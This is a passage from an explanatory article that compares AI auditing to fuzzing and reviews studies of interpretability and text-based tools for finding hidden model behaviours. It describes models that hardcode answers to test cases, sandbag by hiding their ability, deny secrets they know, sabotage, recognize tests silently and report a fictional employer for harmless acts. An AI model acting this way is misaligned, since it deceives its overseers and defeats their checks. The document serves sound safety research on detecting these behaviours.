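| documents | stronger | −3.5 points |
| example conversations | stronger | −3.8 points |

This may help to explain Anthropic's more favourable result, because Marks and colleagues' model had also learned from documents.

The clearest success for internal tools involved a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent identified this in one of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to AI governance, which led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it then succeeded in eight runs. With an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, it succeeded in 14. But with two of the text-only tools, it succeeded in 15.

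Agents can also miss a useful clue. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but agents asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Another tool altered the model's activations to make it more honest. The model then often admitted to faults it didn't have, and success fell to 22.3%. Like crashes caused by a fuzzing harness, these false admissions came from the test itself.

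In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result on a smaller scale. They trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, but deny knowing it. Tools that examined the models' internals consistently beat simple baselines, but text-only methods did best in all three settings.

### Behaviours nobody planted

Training a model on a narrow behaviour can leave unusually clear traces in its activations. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore studied behaviours that nobody had deliberately trained into a model. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function in 26 of 30 answers. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30.

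They collected many such edits, most of them to real user conversations, and asked another model to predict whether each edit would change the behaviour. The predictor saw the conversation and could also use one of three interpretability tools: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. None of the tools improved its predictions. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, they changed its score by between −0.012 and +0.004, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. None of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. Results were similar with a second target model and two other predictors.

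The tools usually showed both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom showed that the first caused the second. The output of the tool that writes descriptions included a stated cause in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered. A planted behaviour often shows up as a concept that doesn't belong in the conversation, such as a secret word, whereas a natural behaviour may involve only concepts already there.

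This is strong evidence against using these tools to explain behaviours whose cause is visible in the prompt, but weaker evidence about hidden causes, because the predictor could already read the whole conversation. The experiment excluded methods that alter activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability, also reports no clear gains from activation oracles, but it relies on work by Karvonen's team.

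Developers already audit models with tools that examine the models' internals. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic used such tools in the safety tests reported in its system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) and Claude Mythos 5 (2026), to look for signs that a model recognized a test without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues say that in such cases the auditors already suspect the answer and the tool supports it. Using internals to interpret a test in this way is different from using them to choose the next one. The cards mostly hedge these findings because nobody can check them independently.

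### No crash and no format specification

One of the two main differences from fuzzing is that no crash marks a failure. AddressSanitizer applies a fixed rule to each memory access, but Petri's judge scores a conversation on 36 scales, one of which is a catch-all for "misaligned behavior". Anthropic acknowledges that reasonable people will disagree about what belongs in that category. For example, some models reported their fictional employer for wrongdoing even when the test made the supposed wrongdoing explicitly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Early judges sometimes flagged conversations that the scoring rules excluded.

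A model's internals might provide a better oracle. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested this on models that deliberately perform below their ability. Sandbagging is hard to detect because a wrong answer looks the same whether the model can't solve the problem or is hiding that it can. Auditors had 160 person-hours to investigate five models, two of which were hiding their ability. They classified only one of the five correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless models as sandbagging.

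The auditors had also used probes, simple classifiers that detect signs of deception in a model's activations. The probes correctly indicated deception in one of the two models, which made them more promising than reading transcripts. They also raised false alarms, because the opposing team had given the models odd habits such as overusing double negatives. In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the auditors could train the models, and training on one correct example of a task restored the full performance of the models that had been hiding it. But training also improved some harmless models, and the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly.

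Auditors do better when a model doesn't try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and flagged neither of the two harmless ones.

The second difference is that a language model has no format specification. A PNG parser rejects a file with a wrong checksum, so a tester can learn the rules and satisfy them, or break them one at a time. A language model accepts almost any text, and no document lists which situations it should handle or how. An unrealistic scenario still produces an answer, so the red team may not notice that the test was invalid.

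Records of real use can fill part of this gap. Karvonen and colleagues started with 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had a model look for surprising answers from Gemma and then edit the prompts to find out what caused them. This produced 1,408 investigations of Gemma's behaviour, which cost about two dollars each and used no access to its internals.
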